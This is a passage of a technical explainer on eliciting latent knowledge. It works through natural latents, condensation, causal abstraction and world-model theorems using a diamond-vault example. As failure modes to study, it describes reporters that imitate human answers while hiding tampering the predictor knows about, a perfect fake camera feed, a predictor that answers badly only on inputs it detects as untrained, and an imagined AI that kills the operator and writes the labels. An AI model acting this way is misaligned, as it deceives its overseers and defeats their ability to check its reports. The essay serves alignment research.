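*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turns this thought about trees into a theorem. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Alice explains what she observes with a latent variable Λᴬ, and Bob with a different one, Λᴮ. Alice wants to be certain that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whatever Λᴮ turns out to be.

By assumption, both models give the same probabilities to a pair of observables, X₁ and X₂, and in each model the latent *mediates* between them. This means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent is known.

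Alice then needs *redundancy*, which means that X₁ alone and X₂ alone must each determine her latent. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature, and given the temperature, the details of two distant chunks are independent.

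Their first theorem is that a latent which mediates determines every variable that is redundant. They prove it with diagrams, but in the exact case a few lines are enough:

1. By redundancy, Λᴬ = g₁(X₁) = g₂(X₂) for some functions g₁ and g₂.
2. Fix a value of Λᴮ. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, and therefore so are g₁(X₁) and g₂(X₂).
3. These two quantities are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of an exact copy of itself only if it doesn't vary.
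4. So each value of Λᴮ leaves only one possible value of Λᴬ.

The second theorem is that no weaker condition guarantees that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁, or he could use X₂ for the same reason. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, X₁ and X₂ must each determine it on their own, which is the redundancy condition.

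It also follows that two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so where these conditions hold, a translation is unique up to a change of labels.

Exact natural latents are rare. One exists only if some quantity can be computed from either observable with certainty and the two have nothing else in common. The theorems would be of little use if they broke down under small errors, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove approximate versions. H(Λ | X) stands for the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains on average once X is known. Let ε_red be the largest such remainder for Alice's latent given either observable, and let ε_med measure how far Bob's latent falls short of mediating. Then

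H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The numerical example is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. Carol flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The redundant variable is the median of the first batch, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often. The second batch nearly always has the same median, so it leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. As a rough check, the medians are likely to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which happens in about 6% of cases, and the uncertainty is then about one bit. By the theorem, the bias determines the first batch's median to within about 0.12 bits.

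The result depends on how one divides the observations. For a die of unknown bias, treating 1,000 rolls as 1,000 separate observables gives a poor bound, because the error grows with the number of observables. Grouping the rolls into two batches of 500 should give a much better bound.

### The diamond behind a perfect fake

The numerical vault from earlier can be used to test Wentworth and Lorell's conditions, although they don't discuss it. Let X₁ and X₂ be two frames of v, each showing a diamond whenever the video does.

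After the routine action, the diamond's presence is a natural latent in the predictor's net, because either frame alone shows whether the diamond is there and the frames share no other information. The owner and the predictor also assign nearly the same probability to the video looking good (90.1% and 90%).

After the exotic action, almost no redundancy remains. The predictor gives the diamond a 14% chance of staying, which is 0.584 bits of uncertainty, and seeing a frame reduces this only to 0.583 bits. Even if the predictor's latents mediate perfectly, the theorem guarantees only that they leave at most 2 × 0.583 = 1.17 bits of uncertainty about the diamond, about twice the initial amount.

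No other way of dividing up the video would help. By definition, a perfect fake makes a world without the diamond produce the same observations as a world with it, so the observations can't determine which world is real.

The owner, however, wouldn't discover it by checking their own net. In that net, a frame leaves only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the diamond, whatever the action, because the owner thinks tampering is rare. Agreement is the condition that visibly fails, since the predictor expects a good video 99.5% of the time and the owner expects one 90.1% of the time. If the owner corrected this one number but still believed that a diamond on screen almost always means a diamond in the room, the theorem would apply and guarantee a translation of the owner's node. That translation would be the human simulator's answer, because the predictor's latents are guaranteed to determine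 the quantity the owner computes from the frames, which is whether a diamond is on screen.

The observables can come from sources other than the camera. A theft also changes the weight of the robber's bag and, some weeks later, the supply of large diamonds for sale. If both nets contain these variables and agree on their probabilities, "gone" may be readable from each of them, and the conditions could hold again. Nobody would need to weigh this particular bag, but both nets would need to model accurately what happens to bags and markets after a theft, and the fake would have to leave those traces unchanged.

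A translation can exist even when the conditions fail. The second theorem concerns a guarantee that holds for every possible Bob, including one whose only latent is the video. The predictor in the numerical vault has a node for the diamond, so f is trivial there. But without the conditions, the owner has no assurance, before looking inside, that the predictor has such a node.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but people's models contain many overlapping concepts. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers this case. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat describes it as a theory of how descriptions of the world divide into conceptual parts. Abram Demski explains the name in *Condensation and relevance* by contrasting condensation with compression, which mixes all the information together. Condensation sorts the information into separate droplets, so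 that answering a typical question requires only a few of them.

*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) describes how condensation scores latent variable models. Each latent variable contributes to some set of observables. A model's score on a group of observables is the sum of the entropies, given their parents, of all the latents that contribute to anything in the group. This score is never less than the entropy of the group, and a perfect condensation reaches that minimum for every group.

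In an invented example of what the score rewards, X₁ consists of a shared coin flip and a private one, and X₂ consists of the same shared flip and another private one. Each observable has an entropy of 2 bits, and their joint entropy is 3 bits.

| How the model stores the flips | Score on X₁ | Score on X₂ | Score on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for the shared flip, one for each private flip | 2 | 2 | 3 |
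| One latent for all three flips | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One latent for the whole of X₁, one for the private part of X₂ | 2 | 3 | 3 |

All three models predict the observables equally well, but only the first is a perfect condensation. Gillen and Chiang make the same comparison for 36 points in four clusters. A model that generates each point from all the earlier ones scores badly on most groups, as does one that generates everything from a single vector. A model with separate latents for cluster centres, pairs of clusters and the common shape scores much better.

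Eisenstat proved that if two models are perfect condensations, their concepts match, meaning that each model's version of a concept is a function of the other's. A concept here is a latent together with all the latents above it. When the scores are slightly short of perfect, information can leak into neighbouring concepts, and a more general theorem bounds how much of a concept one can recover from a slightly larger set of latents in the other model. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case.

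These results support the idea that f exists for a whole system of concepts, provided that both models have sorted their information well. Neither gradient descent nor human education directly minimises that score. The hidden diamond also remains a problem. A perfect condensation requires that each observable determine every latent that contributes to it, and minimising the score removes entropy that the observables don't need, so a diamond whose absence affects no observable drops out of the model.

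### A sincere translator with the wrong dictionary

Even if f exists, training could find another map that fits the owner's words just as well. The owner's answers are a set of sentences, and a translator assigns each word in them some feature of the predictor's net. Many assignments can make the same sentences true. Gödel's completeness theorem says that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation, and a large predictor has many features from which to build one.

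In the numerical vault, the two relevant features are whether the memory is corrupted and whether the diamond is there. The intended dictionary defines "tampering" and "diamond present" directly by these features. An alternative dictionary defines "diamond present" as the diamond being there *or* the memory being corrupted, and "tampering" as always false.

| Memory corrupted | Diamond there | Screen shows | "Diamond present", intended | "Diamond present", alternative |
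|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | diamond | yes | yes |
| no | no | empty pedestal | no | no |
| yes | yes | diamond | yes | yes |
| yes | no | diamond | no | yes |

The owner believes that the screen shows a diamond if there is a diamond or there is tampering. This rule is true in every row under both dictionaries. But the owner's verdicts match the alternative dictionary in all four rows and the intended dictionary in only three. A training method that rewards translations for making the owner's answers true would therefore reward the alternative more.

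A reporter that uses this dictionary is sincere in a limited sense, because it never asserts a sentence that is false as the dictionary interprets it, but it gives the same answers as the human simulator. Rewarding "honest translation" therefore achieves little unless something else determines what the words refer to. Someone translating between two human languages can ask speakers of both to correct mistakes, but nobody can ask the predictor whether a dictionary has misread it.

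Wentworth and Lorell trace the general worry to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who pointed out that two theories can make the same testable predictions with radically different internal structures. They think concepts nevertheless converge a great deal in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word. Neural networks also contain what look like representations of human concepts. This is good evidence against bizarre dictionaries in which "diamond" refers to eggs, but weaker evidence against the alternative in the table, because that alternative is a simple, useful feature that any predictor of videos is likely to represent.

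### Requiring the mechanism to match

A stricter test would require a dictionary to remain correct when someone changes the predictor's values by hand. If we set the feature that supposedly means "diamond present" to "no", the rest of the computation should change as the owner's net implies. Researchers who study neural networks call this match causal abstraction. An algorithm abstracts a network if some map links the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding internal states.

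The alternative dictionary passes this test too. The only way to make its "diamond present" false is to remove the diamond and leave the memory uncorrupted. The screen then shows an empty pedestal, as the owner's net predicts.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved something much more general. If the map can be as complicated as one likes, then any network can be matched to any algorithm for the task that it performs. The theorem has five assumptions:

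- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as with text.
- Every layer of the network keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
- At every layer, some setting of the neurons leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

It also covers only changes that copy in values some real input would produce. Roughly, the result holds because each input produces a unique set of values in every layer. A sufficiently elaborate map can identify the inputs from these values, compute what the algorithm would output after the change, and choose neuron values that produce that output, so the map itself does the algorithm's work.

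The experiments suggest that this also happens in practice. In one task, a language model reads about two friends, Juana and Kristi, who find a mango. The text stops as Kristi hands it to someone, and the model has to supply the other name. Sutter and colleagues took a simple algorithm for this task, trained maps to align it with models of several sizes, and measured how often the model and the algorithm gave the same output after a change. With non-linear maps, agreement reached 100% even for models with random weights, which had learned nothing. With linear maps, only a fully trained model came close to 100%.

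The theorem shows that a perfect map exists but doesn't show that anyone could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. In another task, one algorithm stayed at around 50% with every kind of map they tried, probably because the maps were too small. Still, a good match under a powerful map is poor evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

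Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem but assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they don't always do so. The owner has a harder problem, because in the cases that concern Christiano and colleagues most, the correct f is itself very complicated. A limit strict enough to exclude made-up translations, such as maps that yield a safe diamond from any predictor, might therefore exclude f as well.

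Christiano and colleagues hope that people could recognise the right correspondence if they saw it. They imagine aliens handing us the code of the simulation we live in, together with the program that turns it into video. Discovering the simulation's rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the code and video of ourselves walking around, we might work out within a few years which parts of the code correspond to people and chairs, and the answer might then "click into place". This hope doesn't satisfy them, because they want a description of how people would know that a correspondence was correct, for any net the breaker might propose. A naive search for a correspondence could also return the human simulator.

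## What the Bayes-net model leaves out

Christiano and colleagues expect a real trained predictor to use rules of thumb and raw correlations, to keep different models for different situations, and to mix in deduction, learning and methods nobody has thought of. They don't expect it to consist of one large Bayes net, and they don't propose building one. The predictor in their test case is an ordinary neural network that happens to do Bayes-net inference internally.

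### Why an unrealistic case still counts

Christiano and colleagues defend the model mainly by appealing to the rules of their game, under which one coherent failure is enough to rule out a training strategy. Bayes nets are a plausible way to reason about some parts of the world some of the time, and nothing in the test case is contradictory or physically impossible. The problem also doesn't depend on Bayes nets. An earlier draft covered a wider range of predictors, including ones that make deductions in propositional logic, and Christiano and colleagues found that none of them changed their conclusion.

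They also argue that it would be odd for a reporter to be honest about messy predictors but not about this tidy one, where honesty is easy to describe. This argument is weaker, because a method might work on real networks by relying on a property that the test case lacks. For example, the linear maps discussed earlier might be enough for networks that store facts like the diamond's presence linearly. The breaker can choose a predictor that doesn't store them that way, so the method would fail the test but could still be useful.

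Christiano and colleagues accept that messiness may affect when the problem begins, so a method's failure on Bayes nets doesn't show how likely it is to fail in practice. They imagine a method that works as long as the predictor's net has fewer than 10⁹ parameters. It might keep working on a realistic AI with up to 10¹² parameters, because most of those wouldn't belong to any single model in which the AI does inference. That factor of a thousand could determine whether someone deploying a particular system faces the problem at all. But Christiano and colleagues don't think messiness makes an honest reporter easier to train, and they suspect it makes training one harder.

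"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also describes a strategy for handling a powerful AI with little time to prepare. The strategy is to train many reporters, using different data, penalties and architectures, and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. If each of ten reporters had an independent 30% chance of being honest, at least one would be honest 97% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because the reporters would learn from similar human labels and might well fail together. The strategy also fails if training rewards a reporter for raising alarms or disagreeing with the others. It wouldn't win the game against the breaker, who can suppose that all ten fail, but it could still reduce the risk.

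### Evidence from small networks

Whether real networks do anything like Bayes-net inference is partly an empirical question. *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) studied it in 45 transformers with only 4,051 parameters each. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models.

A small Bayes net generated each group of three symbols in the training text. The net had a parent variable, which was plus or minus with equal probability, and two children that each copied the parent's value with probability p. There were three such nets, with p equal to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, each with its own symbols. The symbols in a group came in random order, so the parent sometimes came last and the transformer had to predict it from the children.

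Bayes' rule gives the exact answer. Each child moves the parent's log-odds by λ = ln(p / (1 − p)) towards the child's own value, so two children that agree move them by 2λ, and two that disagree cancel out. With p = 0.8, one "plus" child makes a "plus" parent 80% likely, and two make it 94% likely.

For one of the three nets, the researchers never trained the transformer to predict the parent from both children. Its error on those cases was about ten times its overall error, but it still did far better than a random baseline, so it had learned something more general than a list of symbol combinations.

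Inside the transformers, one direction in the activations recorded which way the evidence pointed: plus, minus or neither. A later normalisation step strengthened the belief when both children agreed. Mohammadpour and Franke then edited the activations along this direction. If the network really treats the parent as a common cause, changing its belief about the parent should also change its prediction for the child it hasn't seen yet. Bayes' rule fixes the relation between them:

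2 × P(child is plus) − 1 = (2p − 1) × (2 × P(parent is plus) − 1)

With p = 0.8, raising the belief that the parent is "plus" from 80% to 94% should raise the prediction for the unseen child from 68% to 76%. The edited transformers followed this relation closely, especially when p was high.

This is good evidence that the transformers used a belief about the parent to make their predictions, which is a stronger result than being able to read the parent's value off the activations. But the task was much easier than the vault. The parent had its own symbols and appeared in every complete training group, whereas a theft behind a perfect fake never appears on camera. The researchers had also designed the nets, so they knew which variable to look for. The inference was approximate, since two agreeing children moved the log-odds by less than 2λ in the cases the transformer hadn't been trained on.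 The data also couldn't determine the direction of the arrows, because a chain from one child through the parent to the other child would give the same probabilities. Mohammadpour and Franke don't claim that their results carry over directly to large models.

Earlier studies have looked for belief states in transformers. A belief state summarises everything about the past that helps to predict the future, and several studies found its geometry in the activations. These studies mostly used inputs of a kind that the networks had trained on, and didn't always check the result by editing the activations. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes a network that learned to predict legal moves in Othello and formed an internal picture of the board. When researchers edited that picture, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions unlike any in training.

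Finding belief states in a predictor would show that it has latent variables, but not that one of them represents the diamond. Belief states are a summary, and the diamond could be left out of them, just as it can be left out of a condensation.

### What a capable agent must have learned

Several theorems prove that an agent couldn't perform well without some model of its environment. Friedl and colleagues used one of these, by Richens and Everitt, in their proof. It shows how to reconstruct a causal Bayes net from an agent's decisions alone. In a causal Bayes net, the arrows also determine what would happen if someone changed a variable from outside.

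The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent scores a point for correctly answering whether the diamond is present. Someone announces that they will remove the diamond with probability q and otherwise leave everything alone. If the diamond was there with probability P, the best answer switches from "present" to "gone" when

(1 − q) × P = 1/2

An optimal agent that switches at q = 4/9 must therefore behave as if P = 0.9.

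This is partly encouraging for the vault, because a predictor that can also forecast what the camera would show after someone pulls down a fake screen has to keep track of what is behind it. But the theorem requires the agent to perform well under changes to all the relevant variables, which is far more than predicting ordinary videos well. The agent also has to know what has changed, and in the example we could only describe the change because we already shared the concept of a diamond with the agent. The theorem shows that the agent's decisions contain the information in the net, but not where the corresponding nodes are inside the agent.

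Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that pursue goals with many steps. They ask the agent to commit itself to one of two outcomes: that an action will have a certain effect at most k times in n attempts, or that it will do so more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches reveals how likely it takes the effect to be. If the agent can achieve every goal with up to n steps, and its success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, then the error in the recovered probability P is at most

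√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 1/2 and n = 201, the error bound is 0.05 for a perfect agent and only 0.07 for one that succeeds half as often. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem put no limit on the error. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The theorem doesn't cover agents that optimize only for the next step, and a second theorem shows that these agents need not learn the probabilities at all.

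Richens and colleagues suggest that extracting a model this way could help supervisors who know less about the world than their agent does. The vault's owner would get little from it, because the proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment. Richens and colleagues make no claim about how an agent uses its model or what the agent knows. Their "world model" is a table of probabilities for moving from one state to another, which is less than the phrase can suggest. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use the phrase for anything from learned simulators to video generators.

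Two papers from 2026 relax the assumption that the agent sees everything. One of them, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), extends the result to partly hidden environments and to agents that act at random. The goals in this framework refer to states of the environment, so whoever sets them must already have names for those states.

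Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, instead considers bets about future observations. Suppose the more likely side of a bet has probability 1/2 + m, and the agent chooses the other side with probability w. Its loss, as a share of the best achievable score, is

w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

If a diamond will appear on screen with probability 0.9, then m, the distance of that probability from 0.5, is 0.4, and an agent that loses only 1% can bet the wrong way at most 1.1% of the time. A low average loss therefore forces the agent's memory to distinguish between situations that call for different confident bets. But the agent need not represent the hidden states correctly because, as Nayebi points out, different hidden processes can produce identical observable behaviour.

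In the numerical vault, for example, a predictor could store only the chance of a diamond on screen for each of the two actions. It would have no node for the diamond or for tampering, and would still do as well on every bet about whether a diamond will appear on screen. Such shortcuts are plausible only for familiar plans, which is the best reason to expect a good predictor to represent tampering. But that reason depends on how demanding the alternatives are, which these theorems don't measure.

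### Inference that is only approximate

The worked examples in the Bayes-net model use exact probabilities. A large predictor would have to approximate them, and its results might differ from what its own net implies. "What the predictor believes" could then mean either what the net implies or what the predictor has actually worked out. The direct translator reads z, so it reports what the predictor has worked out.

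An approximation can produce states that the net rules out. In the numerical vault, after the exotic action and a good video, the exact probabilities are 95.5% for corrupted memory and 14.1% for a diamond in the room. Suppose the predictor gets both figures right but treats the two nodes as independent when it draws z. In about 3.9% of draws (0.045 × 0.859), the memory will be intact and the diamond gone, although the screen shows a diamond. Both nets give this combination zero probability. An honest reporter would still answer "gone" in the right share of draws, but a consistency check would penalise it for the predictor's approximation.

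Christiano and colleagues expect the basic problem to stay the same if the predictor uses approximate inference or logical deduction, since the translator still has to understand the predictor's intermediate results and put them into human terms. This seems right for the counterexample, because a predictor can work out that a theft will happen without computing every probability exactly. Approximation causes more trouble for proposed solutions that rely on checking probabilities against each other. A reporter could also mix methods, translating directly in some cases and using other tricks in the rest, but Christiano and colleagues expect those tricks to fail often.

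### Predictors that learn or optimise internally

In the Bayes-net model, each of the predictor's nodes has the same meaning on every input, so a single map f is enough. A single map is no longer enough if the predictor learns something new while making a prediction. Suppose the first part of the video shows an unfamiliar robot guard, and the predictor fits a small model to its movements. The fourth hidden number in that model might track the robot's battery on one input and its distance from the door on another. The reporter would need a new f each time, and would have to solve a small ELK problem to find it.

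The original failure can then happen again inside the reporter. Christiano and colleagues describe a "meta-human-simulator", which trains an inner reporter to answer as a human would and passes on its answers. Ordinary training doesn't favor an outer reporter that finds an inner translator if imitating human answers gets the same loss. Computation time need not be the obstacle, because the predictor already solves a learning problem on each input, and an efficient solution to ELK would add little to that.

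The predictor might also optimise its own computation. It could have a scratchpad for calculations and an inner model of which ones are worth doing, much as current language models write out their reasoning before answering. Knowledge could then be in the inner model, in the calculations on the scratchpad, or in both. A powerful optimiser might also detect inputs that could never have appeared in training, and give bad answers only on those.

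Christiano and colleagues sketch a few possible responses:

- Identify the inner model and give it to people, who can then apply ELK to it directly.
- Require a certificate that an answer is good, for example that it comes from the fastest function that does well on the training questions. The reporter could earn the certificate by running the same kind of search on the inner model.
- Do nothing special, in the hope that a good way to train the outer reporter also leads it to train the inner one well.

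They find the last of these implausible for the methods they know. They have very little idea how hard this version of the problem is. It might be easy once someone has solved the fixed-net case, or it might contain most of the difficulty. They expect that the practical measures described earlier, including the use of many reporters, will almost certainly break down for large enough models that optimise internally. A method could therefore pass the Bayes-net test and still fail on such a predictor.

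### People inside the predictor's world

The Bayes-net model keeps the human's net separate from the predictor's. But a predictor for a real vault has to predict what robbers, guards and the owner will do, so it must contain some model of how people think. Christiano and colleagues think that if the predictor and the reporter are trained together, the reporter will almost inevitably reuse this model of people.

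Reuse can reverse the earlier comparison of complexity, in which f took about 400 bits and the human's net took 1,600. Suppose the predictor contains a copy of the human's net, and the simulator needs only 100 bits to find that copy and feed it the video and the actions. The simulator is then shorter than f, even though the translation is easy.

Reuse could also produce a different bad reporter. The human simulator depends only on b, a and v, but a reporter that predicts what the real labellers would write can depend on anything that affects them. In the test with a trusted operator, such a reporter would predict the operator's label. If the plan exploits physics that no person understands, the predicted operator may be as surprised as someone watching the video. Christiano and colleagues also mention a worse possibility, in which the best explanation for such a plan is that someone has assassinated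 the operator and a more intelligent AI is choosing the actions. If that AI also writes the labels, the reporter will give whatever answer the AI would write.

Two worlds with the same video could then get different answers, one from a live operator and one from the AI that replaced them. The same-video property no longer holds, so a test that looks for information beyond the video could pass this reporter, even though the reporter still predicts labels instead of describing the vault.

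### People who do not reason with a fixed net

Real people don't reason from a table of exact probabilities. Someone might believe only that one event makes another more likely, or that a probability is somewhere between 20% and 60%. Their conclusions also depend on which possibilities occur to them, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these possibilities don't correspond neatly to nodes in a Bayes net.

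The vault example still works when the owner's probabilities are quite vague. Suppose the owner can say only that tampering has a probability between 0.1% and 5%, and sees no link between tampering and theft. After seeing a video of a diamond, they put the probability that the diamond is there between 99.4% and 99.99%, so they will approve the exotic plan whichever figure they settle on.

Vagueness is a more serious problem for some of the proposed tests. The test for strange correlations depends on whether people expect the diamond to look safe more often or less often than the predictor predicts. If their estimate is a range that includes the predictor's figure, the test doesn't determine which kind of correlation to penalise.

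People also change their concepts as they learn. An owner may have no settled view on whether "the camera works" covers the cable, then decide that it should after hearing that someone could splice false footage into the cable. A reporter that explains the splice can therefore change what the owner means by the question while answering it. Christiano and colleagues make the related point that, when searching for a better human net, changing a node's meaning is as bad as deleting the node, and worse if the human doesn't notice.

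"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" acknowledges that real learning is more complicated than replacing one net with another, but says this is unlikely to rescue the failed methods. A successful method, however, would have to work with labels from people whose concepts shift during training, and the Bayes-net model gives little guidance on how to do that.

### What counts as knowledge

The breaker has to show that the model knew its answer was wrong, but the Bayes-net model doesn't define knowledge. With a Bayes net, one can usually point to the relevant node. For other predictors, Christiano and colleagues list signs that together strongly suggest knowledge. The table applies them to the numerical vault, where the predictor expects the exotic action to corrupt the camera's memory and the reporter denies any tampering.

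| Sign of knowledge | In the vault |
|---|---|
| The question is clearly about something in the world. | It asks whether anything has corrupted the camera's memory. |
| The two answers are very different. | The reporter gives tampering a probability of 1.1%, and the predictor gives it 95.5%. |
| The thing has observable effects that people roughly understand. | People know that a corrupted camera can show a diamond that isn't there. |
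| The AI understands how people use the words. | It can predict what they would say about tampering, including in imagined cases. |
| The thing matters to the AI's loss. | Corrupted memory changes which videos are likely. |
| A feature of the AI's computation tracks the thing, and this is why the loss is lower. | The node for the memory improves the forecasts. |
| On this input, the same feature earns a lower loss than it would if the other answer were right. | With intact memory, the forecast would do worse. |

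The Bayes net doesn't supply the fourth sign, so we have to assume it. We can check the last sign with numbers. The predictor gives a 99.5% probability to a diamond on screen. If the memory is corrupted, a diamond always appears and the log loss is about 0.005. If the memory were intact, the diamond would stay with probability 0.9 and the screen would otherwise show an empty pedestal, so the same forecast would have an average log loss of about 0.53.

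Christiano and colleagues don't present these signs as a definition. A model might know something without showing all of them, and a breaker might construct a case where a model shows them all but doesn't seem to know. They leave the final decision in such cases to human judgement. They don't expect a formal definition until someone has solved the problem, and they argue that they can do without one for now because existing methods fail even in cases where nobody doubts that the model knows.

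The lack of a definition matters more when we examine a real network. The edits that Mohammadpour and Franke made came close to directly testing whether a feature was responsible for the predictions. But as with the probes discussed earlier, the vault's owner could check a feature only against kinds of tampering that people recognise.

The last sign also depends on a comparison with a world in which the fact is different. Nayebi proves that the probabilities of what follows each action don't, in general, determine what would have happened on the same occasion after a different action. Suppose each of two plans protects the diamond half the time. Those probabilities would be the same whether the plans always succeed on the same nights or one succeeds exactly when the other fails. Changing a fact instead of an action raises a similar difficulty, because we have to decide what else would have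 stayed the same. In the vault we could do this by holding the forecast fixed and changing one node. In a network without recognisable nodes, it isn't clear what to change.
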